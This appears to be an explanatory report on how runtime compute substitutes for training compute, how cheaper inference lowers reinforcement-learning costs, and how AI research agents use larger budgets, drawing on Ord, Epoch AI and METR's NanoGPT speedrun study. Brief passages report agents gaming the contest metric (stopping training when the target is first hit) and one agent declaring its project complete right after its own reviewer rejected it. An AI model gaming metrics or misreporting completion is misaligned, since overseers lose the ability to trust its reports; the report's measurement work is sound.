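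In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord notes that larger models cost more to run anyway, and says that replacing a tenfold increase in training with runtime compute makes each use cost about ten times as much. This fits the calculation above, in which replacing one generation costs 100 times as much. Replacing two generations costs 10,000 times as much, so work that might have cost $1 an hour with a better-trained model would cost $10,000. Running costs fall over time, and how long the cost would stay that high is a separate dispute.

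### How much came from reinforcement learning?

The older estimates treat training compute as one quantity, but reasoning models are trained in two different stages. They first learn to predict text (*pre-training*) and then go through reinforcement learning. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025), Ord tried to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of longer reasoning.

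He plotted a reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used and fitted a trend line. He added the model's predecessor, which had not had the same reinforcement learning, to the chart. The gap between the predecessor's score and the trend line at the same number of tokens is the gain from reinforcement learning. The rest of the rise along the line is the gain from longer reasoning.

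On the hardest questions in MATH, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points. Chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. On GPQA Diamond, reinforcement learning added 9 points, but most of the gain came from using more than ten times as much runtime compute. In posts about the essay, Ord (2025) attributes 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains on the three benchmarks he examined to runtime compute.

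This division depends on which step is counted first. A model without the reinforcement learning probably couldn't make good use of chains 30 times as long. If the extra length would have gained it nothing, one could credit all 34 points on MATH to the training, because none of them would have appeared without it. The figures show that most of the improvement required the longer chains, but not that runtime compute alone would have produced it.

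Ord also compared the returns to scaling reinforcement learning and runtime compute. OpenAI's announcement of o1 charted its AIME scores against reinforcement learning compute and against thinking time, each over about a hundredfold range. More thinking time raised the score from around 20% to around 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from around 33% to around 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in runtime compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. That is an exchange rate of 0.5, compared with his 1.5 for pre-training. Matching a full generation of pre-training would then take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

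The slope could be half as steep if a model's chains of reasoning grow in proportion to the number of training steps it has taken. Each new step would then use more compute than the last, and total compute would grow with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute would allow only ten times as many steps.

### Objections to Ord's figures

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, adding runtime compute often seems more efficient than doing more reinforcement learning. But it doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts and the slopes are based on a few points.

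The slope also depends on the training algorithm. In one set of smaller experiments that Epoch AI cites, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a common older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's comparison would make reinforcement learning as productive as extra thinking at runtime. OpenAI had little reason to make its early reinforcement learning efficient, because that stage was a small part of the total training cost.

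Ord's estimate draws on o1 and on a similar pattern he found in the training curve of its successor, o3, and in comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5. This is better evidence than a single pair of charts, although it all comes from one company over a short period. The pattern might not hold if the training method changes, so the estimate is best treated as a description of those models.

Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning has let models do some tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of runtime compute. An exchange rate between training and runtime compute can't express this kind of gain.

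Another difficulty is that a newer model may use more compute because it is doing larger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring an AI system's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. Suppose an older agent spends $5 on a job that would cost $100 if a person did it, and a newer agent spends $200 on a job that would cost $4,000. Spending per job has risen fortyfold, but both agents cost 5% of the human price. On Redwood Research's definition, the newer agent's success comes from a better model rather than from inference scaling, and someone who looked only at spending per job would wrongly credit runtime compute.

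### Why the rate varies

The exchange rate is *a*/*b*, so it changes with anything that affects how much a model gains from extra thinking, including the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released at the same time, the larger of which had about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from each increase in tokens, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks.

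The SciCode result fits poorly with the idea of an exchange rate between runtime and training compute. If both models think ten times as long, the better-trained model's advantage grows. Ruiloba Portilla finds that this tends to happen on harder benchmarks, though each slope comes from only a few runs. If the pattern holds in research, runtime compute would be a poor replacement for training compute on the problems where a company most wants better researchers.

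How much training compute can be replaced also depends on how well attempts can be checked. In the AlphaCode results, being able to check every attempt raised the reduction in training compute that extra runtime compute could make up for from tenfold to a thousandfold, with the same trained model. An older model may therefore be able to replace a newer one for writing code with a good test suite, but not for deciding which experiment to run, where checking a single idea could take weeks.

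Even for a single task and verifier, the rate at which runtime compute replaces training compute changes along the curve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that the straight lines on charts of runtime scaling are usually the middle of an S-shaped curve. A rate measured in the middle is misleading near the top. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points and a tenfold increase in runtime compute adds 15, it takes about 1.3 tenfold increases in runtime to replace one in training. Once the runtime curve flattens to 2 points per tenfold increase, it takes 10, which is a ten-billion-fold increase in runtime compute.

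Runtime compute can replace training compute only up to a point, because more attempts can't solve a problem on which the model has no chance of success. Suppose an older model has no chance on 20% of the problems in a benchmark, and a newer one can sometimes solve them. The older model can never score above 80%, even with perfect checking and unlimited runtime compute.

Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus in every release period he examined. The best scores at a given number of tokens rose over time, and newer models could generally use more tokens before levelling off, but the gain from each increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise says that runtime compute can replace training compute only within a limited range, often a few factors of ten. Most of the evidence concerns single answers, so combining longer reasoning, repeated sampling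 and good checking might extend that range. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to reduce the training compute needed by no more than two or three factors of ten unless answers were easy to check, because techniques that work in similar ways add little to each other.

### When runtime compute is a good substitute

Within its range, the trade can be worthwhile even at a poor rate, because a developer pays for extra thinking only on the tasks that need it. Suppose a company has spent *T* training a model and would normally spend *u* running it on a set of tasks. A model with ten times the training compute would cost another 9*T* to train, if the company had to scale up the same training run, and about 3.2*u* to run on those tasks. At Ord's rate, matching it with the old model would take 32 times the usual runtime budget, or 32*u*. The two options cost the same when *u* is about 0.3*T*,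 and longer thinking is cheaper when *u* is smaller.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a chatbot answering 300 million people once a day for a year, at 1,000 tokens each, would use about ten times as much compute as training a model the size of GPT-3. A research team with a few hundred hard problems may use far less compute at runtime than training took. They therefore expected companies to serve the public with models that are cheap to run and to use more runtime compute on a small scale, perhaps to speed up their own AI research. A company with the newest model could also use extra runtime compute to get results like those of a better-trained model before that model exists, though at a higher cost per answer.

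Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if more of one makes up for less of the other, and *complements* if each is worth more when there is more of the other. Runtime and training compute look like substitutes over one or two orders of magnitude on problems that both models can solve. On harder problems, and near the plateau, they look more like complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that model capability and runtime compute are complements in AI research. If they are strong complements, a shortage of runtime compute would reduce what a company gains from a better model.

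A takeoff model with a fixed exchange rate between runtime and training compute would leave out both effects. It would imply that a company with enough chips could turn an old AI model into an arbitrarily good researcher, and it would not account for how much more a better AI model can do with a large amount of runtime compute.

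## How does cheaper inference feed back into training?

The exchange rate is defined between training and runtime compute as two separate budgets, but much of modern training consists of running a model, so cheaper inference also lowers the cost of training. During reinforcement learning, a reasoning model generates thousands of attempts at problems so that the developer can find out which ones to reinforce. Developers also run finished models to write training material for new ones.

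### One step of reinforcement learning

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide a training step into four phases:

1. **Generation.** The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch. With 256 problems and 16 attempts at each, it writes 4,096 attempts, or about 16 million tokens if the average attempt has 4,000.
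2. **Scoring.** A verifier gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. **Updating.** The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely.
4. **Synchronising.** The software copies the new parameters to the chips that generate text, and the next step begins.

The first phase is inference, and developers run it on the same kind of software they use to answer customers' questions. The second phase is also partly inference if another model does the scoring. Only the third phase changes the model being trained.

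One common method, group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt relative to a group of attempts at the same problem. The score is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the correct ones score about +1.7 and the incorrect ones about −0.6. If all 16 get the same reward, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem even though the developer has paid for every attempt.

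Unlike pre-training text, these attempts soon go out of date because each update changes what the model would write. The developer therefore has to keep generating new ones.

### Generation's share of the cost

The share of a training step spent on generation depends heavily on the length of the attempts. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two reasoning models for Cantonese, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, that went through two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first stage, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. In the second, where the models reasoned at much greater length, it took 81% and 87%.

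Measurements elsewhere vary widely. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four training algorithms with a small model. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% when attempts can run to 16,000 tokens. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model at the same limit, and over 95% at limits of 32,000 tokens or more. Gholipour and colleagues' own measurements are lower, at 49% for fairly short responses and 58% for longer reasoning.

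These are mostly shares of time, and generation's share of the arithmetic is much smaller. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so if the model learns once from every token it writes, generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic. Generation takes so much longer because the model has to write each attempt one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. During the update, they can process all the tokens of an attempt together.

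Some of the time is also spent waiting for the longest attempts to finish. In the Cantonese project, the larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit. At 100 tokens a second, an average attempt would take 37 seconds and the longest 164 seconds, and the update could not start until the longest had finished. *History Rhymes* describes a training step in which the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

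Reinforcement learning can also account for a large share of total training compute. The Cantonese project used 1,697 chip-hours for its main reinforcement learning stage, compared with 327 for all other stages combined, including further pre-training. These figures exclude the original pre-training because the team started with existing models. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, a frontier model.

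### What happens when generation gets cheaper

Suppose generation takes 70% of the cost of a training run and becomes twice as cheap. Its cost falls from 70 to 35, the other 30 stays the same, and the run costs 65 instead of 100, or 35% less. More generally, if generation has a share *s* of the cost and becomes *k* times cheaper, the cost of the run falls to this fraction of what it was:

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

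One improvement therefore counts toward both inference and training efficiency. A company that halves the cost of generating tokens can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips and train the next model for 35% less. Counting both gains is correct, because the company generates tokens both when it runs the researchers and when it trains the model. But a forecaster who estimates training efficiency from the falling cost of training has already included the 35%, and would count it twice by adding a further training gain for cheaper generation.

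Each further gain in inference efficiency reduces the cost of a training run by less, unless the developer changes how it trains. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a conservative estimate that runtime efficiency improves about threefold a year for models with published parameters. If generation starts at 70% of a training run's cost, the first threefold gain makes the run about 1.9 times cheaper, and generation's share falls to 44%. The next threefold gain makes the run 1.4 times cheaper. Developers may use the savings to generate longer attempts or more of them, which would keep generation's share high.

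Cheaper inference can also improve the trained model by allowing more attempts at each training problem. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts all fail 85% of the time, so the model usually learns nothing. With 256 attempts, they all fail only 8% of the time. A developer who can generate tokens at one-sixteenth of the price can therefore train on problems that were previously too hard to be useful, though the training run may cost as much as before.

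The size of the gain depends on whether the forecaster measures compute in dollars or in operations. Suppose generation accounts for 70% of the training bill but only a quarter of the operations. If the developer halves the cost of generation by keeping the chips busier, the bill falls by 35%, but the number of operations stays the same, so a measure of training efficiency based on operations would show no improvement. If the developer instead halves the operations needed for each generated token, the total number of operations falls by 12.5%.

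Some savings on customers' requests don't carry over to training. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens during generation have to match those the training software calculates. Storing the parameters less precisely might make serving customers cheaper, but it could distort the updates during training. Starting the next batch before the update has finished reduces waiting, but then some attempts come from an out-of-date version of the model.

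A method that makes each attempt cheaper could also make it less useful, so the model needs more attempts to reach the same quality. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for reducing the cost of generation, and only 12 were reported to both make generation cheaper and reduce how much was needed. Published speed-ups are therefore a poor guide to how much they reduce the cost of training a model to a given quality.

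### Long thinking as training data

*Distillation* means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. DistilBERT used it to produce a smaller model, but developers can also use it to reduce how much reasoning a model does before it answers. An expensive system reasons at length about a question, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, and a cheaper model learns to give the resulting answer directly.

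Suppose the expensive system uses 30,000 tokens per question and the cheaper model can learn to answer in 1,000. Producing a million training examples with the expensive system takes 30 billion tokens. The cheaper model then saves 29,000 tokens per question, so it offsets the tokens used for the examples after a little over a million questions. Offsetting the training itself takes additional questions. Halving the price of the expensive system's tokens halves the cost of the examples.

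If the cheaper model kept all the quality, a company could run 30 times as many automated researchers at a level that previously required long thinking. It would probably lose some quality, because some problems need many steps of calculation and a short answer has less room for them, however good the training examples are.

Developers can also pre-train models on text that other models have written, which they call *synthetic data*. Ord argues that the web still has about 30 times as much text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4, but that good text is scarce. A reasoning model could write large numbers of proofs and programs, which the developer would test before adding the best to the training data. For subjects without a definite test, Ord suggests that models could write many essays, edit them heavily and keep those that seem most original, insightful and accurate. This would be harder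 to do well, because the developer would rely on a judgment of quality instead of a proof checker or a test suite.

Anthropic says it already uses its models in this way. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's 2026 filing to sell shares lists generating and processing training data among Claude's growing uses, and describes a feedback loop in which each version helps to build the next. A company selling shares has reason to present this favourably, but also legal reasons to be accurate. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also think it plausible that reasoning models are already improving the training data for their successors.

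### Amplifying and distilling in a loop

A developer can *amplify* a model by giving it more runtime compute, distil the better results into a new model, and then repeat the process with the new model. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

As Ord describes it, AlphaGo Zero used a neural network that predicted, from a given position, which moves a skilled player would choose and who would win. The network began with random parameters. DeepMind had two copies play 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program explored possible continuations, running the network thousands of times, so the moves were better than those the network predicted without search. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with search and the winner of each game. The improved network guided the search in the next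 round.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Ord calculates that this was about 1,160 rounds, or one roughly every 50 minutes.

The final program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Distillation had brought the network itself to roughly professional level, but search still added more than 2,000 points. In the Forethought version of his essay, Ord explains that progress stopped when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of its own search. If automated researchers reached a similar limit, their quick answers would have improved a great deal, but their best work would still need long thinking.

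For language models, Ord suggests starting with a model like GPT-4o, letting it reason at length, and training a new model to give equally good answers without the reasoning. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, may be a partial example, since Ord cites reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to produce training data for it. Ord's account includes no confirmation from OpenAI, and this would be only one round of the process.

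Ordinary reinforcement learning on a reasoning model also resembles the loop. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, 16 attempts will include a correct answer 99% of the time. A reliable verifier can identify that answer, and the training update then makes a single attempt more likely to succeed. But the trained model usually still reasons at length, often longer than before. AlphaGo Zero's training moved the results of search into a network that could play without searching, whereas reinforcement learning on reasoning models mostly improves how they use runtime compute and does not remove the need for it.

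### From more data to self-improvement

Ord considers a wide range of outcomes from using inference during training. At one end, synthetic data would relieve a shortage of good text and let developers return to ordinary scaling of pre-training. At the other, repeated amplification and distillation would become a form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model's main task is to improve its own abilities. He argues that earlier systems of this kind were limited to narrow subjects such as Go, but a language model could credibly learn to improve its general intelligence.

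The speed of this feedback depends largely on how long each round takes. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for GPT-4.5 lasted between 90 and 165 days. If every round needed a new 90-day pre-training run, a developer would get about four rounds a year, and AlphaGo Zero's 1,160 rounds would take nearly three centuries. The faster outcome requires rounds much shorter than a full pre-training run, such as distillation into an existing model.

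Improvement also levels off if the gains shrink too quickly from one round to the next. If the first round adds 10 points on some test and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before, the total gain cannot exceed 50 points. Ord warns that the process might level off quickly, or might need a larger model at each round, which would increase the cost of both training and running the model. The process might also take years of engineering to get working.

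The loop also needs a way to tell better results from worse ones. In Go, a program can determine the winner from the rules with almost no computation. Ord thinks the method might work for mathematics and programming but not for other subjects, which would produce models with superhuman abilities in only a few areas. Without an outside check, a new model could learn its predecessor's mistakes along with its good ideas.

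In October 2025, Ord noted that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with such a loop for language models, and called this a reason for doubt. The later statements from Anthropic and from Genewein and colleagues support the view that models help produce training data, but they are not evidence of many fast rounds in which each model substantially surpasses the last.

### What company accounts count as training

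The *final training run*, which produces a released model, takes up a small part of what companies spend on research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The estimates have wide margins of error. Excluding video models, for instance, would lower MiniMax's share to about 12%.

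For OpenAI, this means about $500 million out of $5 billion. Epoch AI puts its separate inference spending that year at $1.8 billion, based on press reports of documents that included projections for the last three months. That is about a quarter of the combined total, but it mainly covers serving customers. The attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning count as research and development, so the share of compute used to run models was higher.

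Anthropic's more recent accounts also count Claude's work for the company's researchers as a research cost, even though the chips do the same thing when Claude works for a customer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that at least 66% went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

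| Activity | What the chips do | Usual place in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a released model | Learn from existing text | Final training run |
| Attempts during its reinforcement learning | Run the model | Final training run |
| Writing synthetic data | Run a model | Other research and development |
| Automated researchers at work inside the company | Run a model | Other research and development |
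| Answering customers | Run a model | Inference |

Synthetic data is the hardest of these to classify, because the compute used to generate it is runtime compute for the model that writes it and training compute for the new model it helps to produce. Ord counts inference used during training as training compute, and says it would count towards the European Union's legal threshold for powerful models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, avoids the problem by listing synthetic data separately. It projects that a leading company will eventually use 20% of its compute to generate synthetic data and 5–10% to run its automated researchers.

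These categories affect how much a company gains from cheaper generation. If the final training run is 10% of research and development spending, making it 35% cheaper saves only 3.5% of the total. But experiments often include reinforcement learning. If half of research and development compute went to reinforcement learning, and generation took 70% of that half, then halving the cost of generation would save 17.5% of the total. Denain and Wu's figures do not show which case is closer to the truth, because they do not separate generation from the rest of the research budget.

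## What do AI research agents gain from a larger runtime budget?

Most of the scaling curves described so far come from questions with one correct answer. In AI research, the task is often to improve a number, such as the time a training program takes, with no fixed endpoint. A research agent also needs chips to run its experiments and time to wait for the results. A larger budget can therefore mean more tokens, more experiment compute, more hours or more attempts, and these don't all help equally.

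### Agents lead early and people lead late

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, released RE-Bench in 2024 to compare agents with people on AI research engineering. METR plotted both groups' scores against time and against money, excluding the cost of experiments. Agents scored higher than people on small budgets and lower on large ones. PaperBench, a benchmark from 2025, shows a similar crossover. In a July 2026 note by Cunningham, Shetty, Cheng and Rush, METR still considers this a good description of how agents perform.

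METR explains the crossing by comparing research to picking apples. Agents pick the low apples cheaply but can't reach the high ones. Even if an agent achieves more than a person with $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run takes most of the low apples.

For example, a program might have 100 possible improvements of equal value, of which an agent can find only ten. If the agent finds one for every $100 it spends and a person finds one for every $1,000, then after spending $1,000 each, the agent has found all ten and the person has found one. The person catches up at $10,000 and leads from then on.

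Making the agent ten times cheaper to run would not move the crossing point. The agent would find its ten improvements for $100 instead of $1,000, but the person would still catch up at $10,000. The agent's lead lasts longer only if it can find more kinds of improvement. If real research agents are like this, cheaper inference lets a company find the easy improvements sooner but doesn't increase their number.

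### More attempts, more hours and more hardware

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) varied several kinds of budget separately. It gave agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a dataset. An agent earned a medal if its entry would have placed high enough on the original leaderboard. Bronze required a place in the top 40% in small competitions and the top 10% in the largest. The standard budget was one attempt of up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics chip.

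| Model | Change in budget | Medals before | Medals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1 attempt to 8 | 16.9% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1 attempt to 6 | 8.7% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24 hours to 100 | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 graphics chip to 2 | 8.7% | 10.2% |

Eight attempts doubled the share of competitions in which o1-preview won a medal, from 16.9% with a single attempt. But if the attempts had been independent and the competitions equally hard, it would have won a medal in 77% of them. The agent was evidently winning many of the same competitions again, as in the benchmarks of mixed difficulty described earlier.

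GPT-4o gained more from six 24-hour runs than from one 100-hour run. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, which counts a competition as won if any attempt earns a medal, so the agent never has to choose among its attempts. A second GPU made no clear difference. The gain was within the margin of error, and GPT-4o did about as well with no GPU at all. Chan and colleagues read several logs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

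MLE-bench compares agents with humans by leaderboard position and doesn't measure how human performance changes with budget. The human competitors used whatever time and hardware they had, so the results don't show at what budget people would overtake the agents.

Later agents made better use of long runs. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested a Meta agent system on 30 of the competitions and measured its percentile rank, where 100 is first place on the leaderboard and 0 is last. The system ran eight agents in parallel, each with its own chip, and reached 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72. Tripling the budget from 192 to 576 chip-hours added 1.6 points, although each point is harder to gain near the top of a leaderboard.

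The system's design mattered more than the extra two days. AIRA2 passed the strongest earlier agent's score of 72.7 with only 24 chip-hours, or three hours on eight chips. In the more demanding competitions, an agent that waits for each experiment to finish can test only 1 to 20 solutions a day, while eight agents can test about eight times as many.

Earlier agents had also tended to get worse during long searches, apparently because they overfitted to the data they used to check their solutions. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues scored every solution on the same hidden data and kept a separate set for choosing the final one, performance kept improving with more compute. They concluded that noisy scoring had caused most of the earlier decline, so when an agent stops improving with more compute, the cause may be how it checks its work rather than the limits of the model.

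### Budgets that agents leave unused

A larger runtime budget doesn't help an agent that stops early. In MLE-bench, two of the three agent programs often ended their runs well before the 24-hour limit, sometimes within minutes. AIDE, which produced the scores in the table, repeatedly prompted the model to improve its solution until time ran out.

Stopping early is still a problem with much newer models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They did the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both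 clear rejections.

Both runs ended with less than half of the token budget spent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. Another agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and then never changed its approach, although 110 hours remained before the original deadline. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people who work at a different speed.

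Agents respond to the budget they are told they have. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes Malena, an engineering agent that ran on the same model under several time limits. The prompts were almost identical except for the limit and the reminders of the time left. Performance rose steadily with the limit, but runs with different limits also differed at the same elapsed time, probably because an agent that expects more time explores more before settling on a solution. A long run stopped after two hours is therefore not a good test of what the agent can do with a two-hour budget.

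Agents that keep working may still gain little from the extra time. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test on real AI research tasks, most gains came early and performance typically levelled off after about nine hours. Agents then used a growing share of their compute on retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments. This plateau is consistent with agents losing track of their work as the record of it grows, and better memory might help.

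*MLS-Bench* (2026) also found that the gains from extra compute were limited. Results on easier machine-learning tasks improved but soon levelled off, and on harder tasks they levelled off below the strongest human-designed method in the comparison. In a separate experiment on five language-model pre-training tasks, letting agents divide a limited amount of compute among experiments of different sizes generally led to worse results than the usual set-up. Agents also improve slowly at choosing among ideas as their budget grows. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an agent picked the better research candidate 78.5% of the time with five minutes for pilot experiments and 84.0% with four hours.

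### Measuring the crossing point in dollars

In its July note, METR defines the *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, which is where the two curves cross. The agent gives better value until spending reaches that budget, after which the person does.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR had already argued in April that such contests are useful because they resemble real AI research and have a long record of human contributions. The measurement has four steps:

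1. **Price human progress.** Two leading contributors estimated that they spent 142 hours on six improvements totalling 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a model estimate the effort behind every recent contribution and corrected for its tendency to guess too low, which gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, METR rounded the cost to $2,500 for each 1%.
2. **Run the agent.** Each of six models started from the contest's 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Runs lasted up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including both tokens and the chips for experiments.
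3. **Retest its results.** Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that only look faster. METR ran each claimed improvement at least 40 more times.
4. **Find where the curves cross.** METR compared the agent's confirmed improvement at each level of spending with what a person would have achieved for the same money.

The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared after retesting, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The next table gives the two highest horizons, along with METR's results for a lower and a higher price of human progress.

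| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

At $2,500 per 1% of speedup, a horizon of $3,300 corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3%. Opus 4.8 reached about 1.5% by the end of its run. The expected speedup from a person with the full $10,000 was about 4%, so the agent was the better choice only for a small project.

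The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work. When the price rises from $2,500 to $10,000, the horizons rise about fourfold, because the agents' curves are nearly flat by then and a person needs four times as much money to catch up. When the price falls to $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks to $120, because the person is ahead almost from the start. The models' ranking is also uncertain because their horizons are so close. The confirmed speedups are firmer evidence than the dollar figures.

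Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, leaving 10–30% for tokens. If tokens had been ten times cheaper and nothing else had changed, these runs would have cost only 9–27% less. METR thinks its set-up wasted a lot of experiment compute, because each agent had 32 chips available throughout. But it doesn't expect a more efficient set-up to greatly change the horizon or the largest speedup an agent reached.

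The two contributors each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR therefore left compute out of the human cost. The contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so the agents' many failed experiments alone are not a sign of poor research.

The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' changes acceptable. These changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, mostly with small changes to the same few settings. Its best idea was a faster way of loading data, which it found by measuring how long each part of a training step took. Less useful changes included stopping as soon as the model first reached the target quality, which would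 not carry over to other models.

METR also proposes measuring how much money an agent saves. A company should use the agent until another dollar would buy more progress from a person, then switch to the person. If an agent improves a program by 1% for $500 and then finds nothing more, its horizon is $2,500, because a person needs that much to match it. The company saves $2,000 by using the agent first. For agents whose gains shrink more gradually, the saving is considerably smaller than the horizon.

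The results probably understate the agents' ability. AI systems had already contributed to the starting program, so some of the easier improvements were gone. An agent told that it had only $3,000 might also have spent it better than agents spent the first $3,000 of a longer run, as Malena's results suggest. The results could also overstate the agents' ability, because the companies may have trained their models on this contest. In earlier runs from a much older record, models reused improvements they had memorized from later records, and METR excluded those runs.

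The study also covers only agents working alone. A researcher who uses an agent for the right parts of a project should do better than either would alone, though METR notes that people with AI help have sometimes done worse than people without it. Even the best horizon is small compared with the total human effort on the contest, which was worth roughly $250,000. METR concludes that agents working alone had little effect on progress in the contest.

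If agents' returns no longer fell faster than people's, the measure would stop working because the curves would never cross, so there would be no budget above which hiring people was better. METR says that if this happened across frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

### A larger budget or a newer model?

A larger budget sometimes makes up for an older model. GPT-4o won medals in 17.0% of MLE-bench competitions with six attempts, almost exactly what o1-preview achieved with one. But this comparison measures budget in attempts, and o1-preview probably used more tokens in each.

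On the NanoGPT speedrun, the benefit of a larger budget depended on the model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made little or no progress early on and then stopped improving. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with roughly equal gains each time it doubled. The same extra spending therefore produced more improvement with the newer models, as one would expect if model quality and runtime compute are complements on difficult research.

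The newest models may be much better at this task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which reports results on the company's own NanoGPT evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 2.65%, GPT-5.6 Sol 9.69%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, 14.5%. OpenAI lists these scores without the budgets used, so the newer models may have achieved more with the same resources or used more resources. Terra's lead over Sol also suggests that the test is noisy or rewards something other than general ability.

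Anthropic's results on a training-code task have the same problem. The company asks its models to speed up a program that trains an AI model. It reported a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. The later model was better, but it may also have used many more tokens and experiments, because better models can keep working usefully for longer. The 17-fold difference can include both effects.

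Separating them takes four measurements, with each model on both a small and a large budget. The following numbers are invented, except for the 3 and the 52:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 3 times | 5 times |
| Newer model | 20 times | 52 times |

Here the newer model gives a gain of about 7-fold on the small budget and about 10-fold on the large one. The larger budget gives a gain of 1.7-fold with the older model and 2.6-fold with the newer one. There is no single correct way to divide the 17-fold total between the model and the budget, because each change increases the gain from the other. A forecaster who has only the 3 and the 52 can't tell whether both changes contributed in this way or almost all of the gain came from the model.

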